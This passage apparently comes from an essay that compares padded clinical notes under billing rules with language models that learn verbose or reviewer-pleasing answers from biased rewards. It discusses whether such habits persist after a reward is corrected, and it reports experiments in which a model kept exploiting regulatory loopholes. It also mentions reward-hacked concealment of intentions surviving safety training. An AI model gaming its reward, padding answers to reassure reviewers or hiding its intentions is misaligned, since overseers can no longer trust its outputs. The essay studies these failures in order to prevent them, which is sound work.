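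A daily sample of 50 high-reward conversations finds common problems quickly but can miss rare ones. If a trick appears in 5 percent of these conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a day is 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it appears in 1 percent, the chance is 39 percent in a day and about 92 percent over five days.

Reviewers may not recognize a trick even when they see it. Repeated sympathy is obvious, but they may mistake a long list of precautions for thoroughness. Contractors who reviewed notes had similar difficulty with irrelevant text.

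Doctors may also add text because they expect an audit. A model has no such incentive unless reviewers' judgments affect its reward. If they do, the model could similarly learn to add text that reassures reviewers.

Larger penalties may not solve the problem. In simulations based on real regulations, Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the score by up to 20. This delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that regulators had later closed.

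Another option is to vary what gets checked. Manheim suggests setting the weights of some measures at random or after the work is done, so people can't aim at a fixed formula. The main drawbacks he gives are that participants may find this unfair and get feedback later. Unfairness is less of a problem when training a model, but random weights still make the reward noisier.

### Changing the template

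The largest reductions in note length came from new templates. For a model, the closest equivalents are a standing instruction to answer briefly and training on short example answers. Both change the model's default answers directly, without relying on a corrected reward.

General advice is weaker than a new template, because a doctor can agree with the advice and keep using the old template. For example, UTHealth Houston's *Why Clear Clinical Notes Matter (and Why Longer Isn’t Better)* tells clinicians that a clear note of two or three pages is often stronger than 15 pages of copied data. A standing instruction to a model is more like a new template, because the model receives it with every question.

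The comparison is less encouraging if the reward still favors long answers. Geisinger deleted text from its emergency template when the billing rules also stopped rewarding that text. A developer who trains a model on short examples and then goes back to the old reward may see the answers grow again. Interns did shorten their notes under the old billing rules, but their pay didn't depend on the billing level, so their example doesn't show whether a model's answers would stay short under the old reward. A short default can also leave out something important, so it needs checking against cases such as the sore calf.

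### Length penalties

None of the billing reforms charged doctors for writing longer notes, so we can't tell from the fact that notes stayed long whether a length penalty would work for doctors or for models.

The Taiwanese restriction on copying came closer to a length penalty, but it targeted similarity to earlier documents, so a doctor could satisfy it by rewording a long note. The evidence on length penalties has to come from AI experiments, in which the penalties shorten answers but can also make them worse.

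### Whether verbosity outlasts the reward

Whether a verbose model stays verbose after developers correct its reward depends on where retraining starts and on whether the corrected reward favors shorter answers. The billing reforms don't show that it will, since old note templates stay in place partly because somebody has to edit them.

The earlier formula, in which a score difference d multiplies a fully optimized model's odds by e^(d/k), illustrates both points. Suppose k is 0.25 and a model at first writes the short and padded answers about the calf equally often. The biased reward scores the padded answer half a point higher, so the model learns to favor it by about 7 to 1 (e²). The developers then remove the length bonus and retrain, with the same penalty for drifting from whichever model they start from.

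| Scores under the corrected reward | Retrained from the verbose model | Retrained from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer leads by one point | 7 to 1 for the short answer | 55 to 1 for the short answer |
| Both answers score the same | 7 to 1 for the padded answer | Even |

If the corrected reward scores padded and unpadded answers the same, the model keeps padding, much as old template text stayed in notes after the billing reforms. If it scores padded answers lower, the habit should reverse, though less completely than if the developers had started training again from scratch.

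Real training does not reach this limit, and a model can learn only from answers it writes. If a verbose model writes a short answer once in 100 attempts and training compares answers in groups of eight, about 92 percent of groups contain no short answer (0.99⁸). The reward can still favor the shorter of two long answers, so length may fall gradually.

The length experiments by Li and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues compared separate training runs with and without a correction. They show whether the correction prevents long answers, but not whether it shortens the answers of a model that already writes long ones. To test this directly, researchers could train a model until its answers doubled in length, correct the reward, and continue training. They would then compare it with a copy of the original model trained only on the corrected reward. If the difference in length disappeared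 within a few hundred steps, the lesson from clinical notes would not apply.

Wang and colleagues cite evidence that some behavior learned through reward hacking can survive later safety training. But they are discussing serious misbehavior, such as concealing intentions, and a habit of writing long answers may be easier to remove.

### Whether pressure moves elsewhere

The billing reforms are also uncertain evidence that pressure moves to whatever a score still counts. Billing levels rose as soon as histories and examinations stopped counting, which resembles how the length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* made a model more confident and less accurate. But the reformers may have wanted part of the rise in billing levels.

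Lamparth and colleagues use "bias substitution" to mean that correcting one irrelevant feature changes another without improving true quality. Medical decision-making, however, is a relevant feature of a visit, and part of the rise probably corrected earlier underpayment, as in the dermatology example. Apathy's Penn LDI post reports that endocrinologists also raised their share of level 5 visits, from 15 to 19 percent, and says the extra spending "isn't necessarily problematic." He is more concerned that specialists gain more than primary care doctors.

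Unnecessary tests or prescriptions would be a better example of substitution. Researchers could look for them by checking whether orders rose for patients with the same complaint and whether reviewers thought those orders were needed. Billing levels alone can't distinguish substitution from fairer payment. Both could have happened at once. If they did, and the overall result was better, the reform would be a "contaminated success" in Lamparth and colleagues' scheme.

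Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers have a similar problem if they test a corrected reward only on a fixed set of answers. Removing a bias, moving it and overcorrecting it can all produce the same test scores, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training on the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking those new answers for several features at once, including length, confidence and agreement with the user. For billing, the equivalent is to study visits after a reform, because rescoring old notes under new rules can't show how doctors will respond.

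Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether closing one loophole leads to another. They built 32 simulations from real regulations, removed regulators' later fixes, and trained a model to write strategies that scored well. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it. The model's strategies matched 61 percent of the historical fixes. In five longer runs, the model kept finding loopholes, and its later strategies often followed the wording of the new rules while using the same underlying exploit.

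This supports the idea that closing one loophole shifts the pressure to others, but it doesn't show that closing loopholes is pointless. In four of the five longer runs, scores peaked early and then declined, so the added rules reduced what the model could gain from exploitation. However, another language model simulated the consequences, and the model in training, unlike a doctor filling in a template, was explicitly told to pursue a high score.

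Liu and colleagues suggest using the same method to test proposed regulations before they take effect, with experts checking any loopholes the model finds. Manheim similarly advises designers to imagine how people could game a measure before adopting it. A developer could test a rubric this way by training a small model on it and reading the highest-scoring answers. If those answers all mention drinking water and none advises a check today, the developer can fix the rubric before using it to train a larger model.
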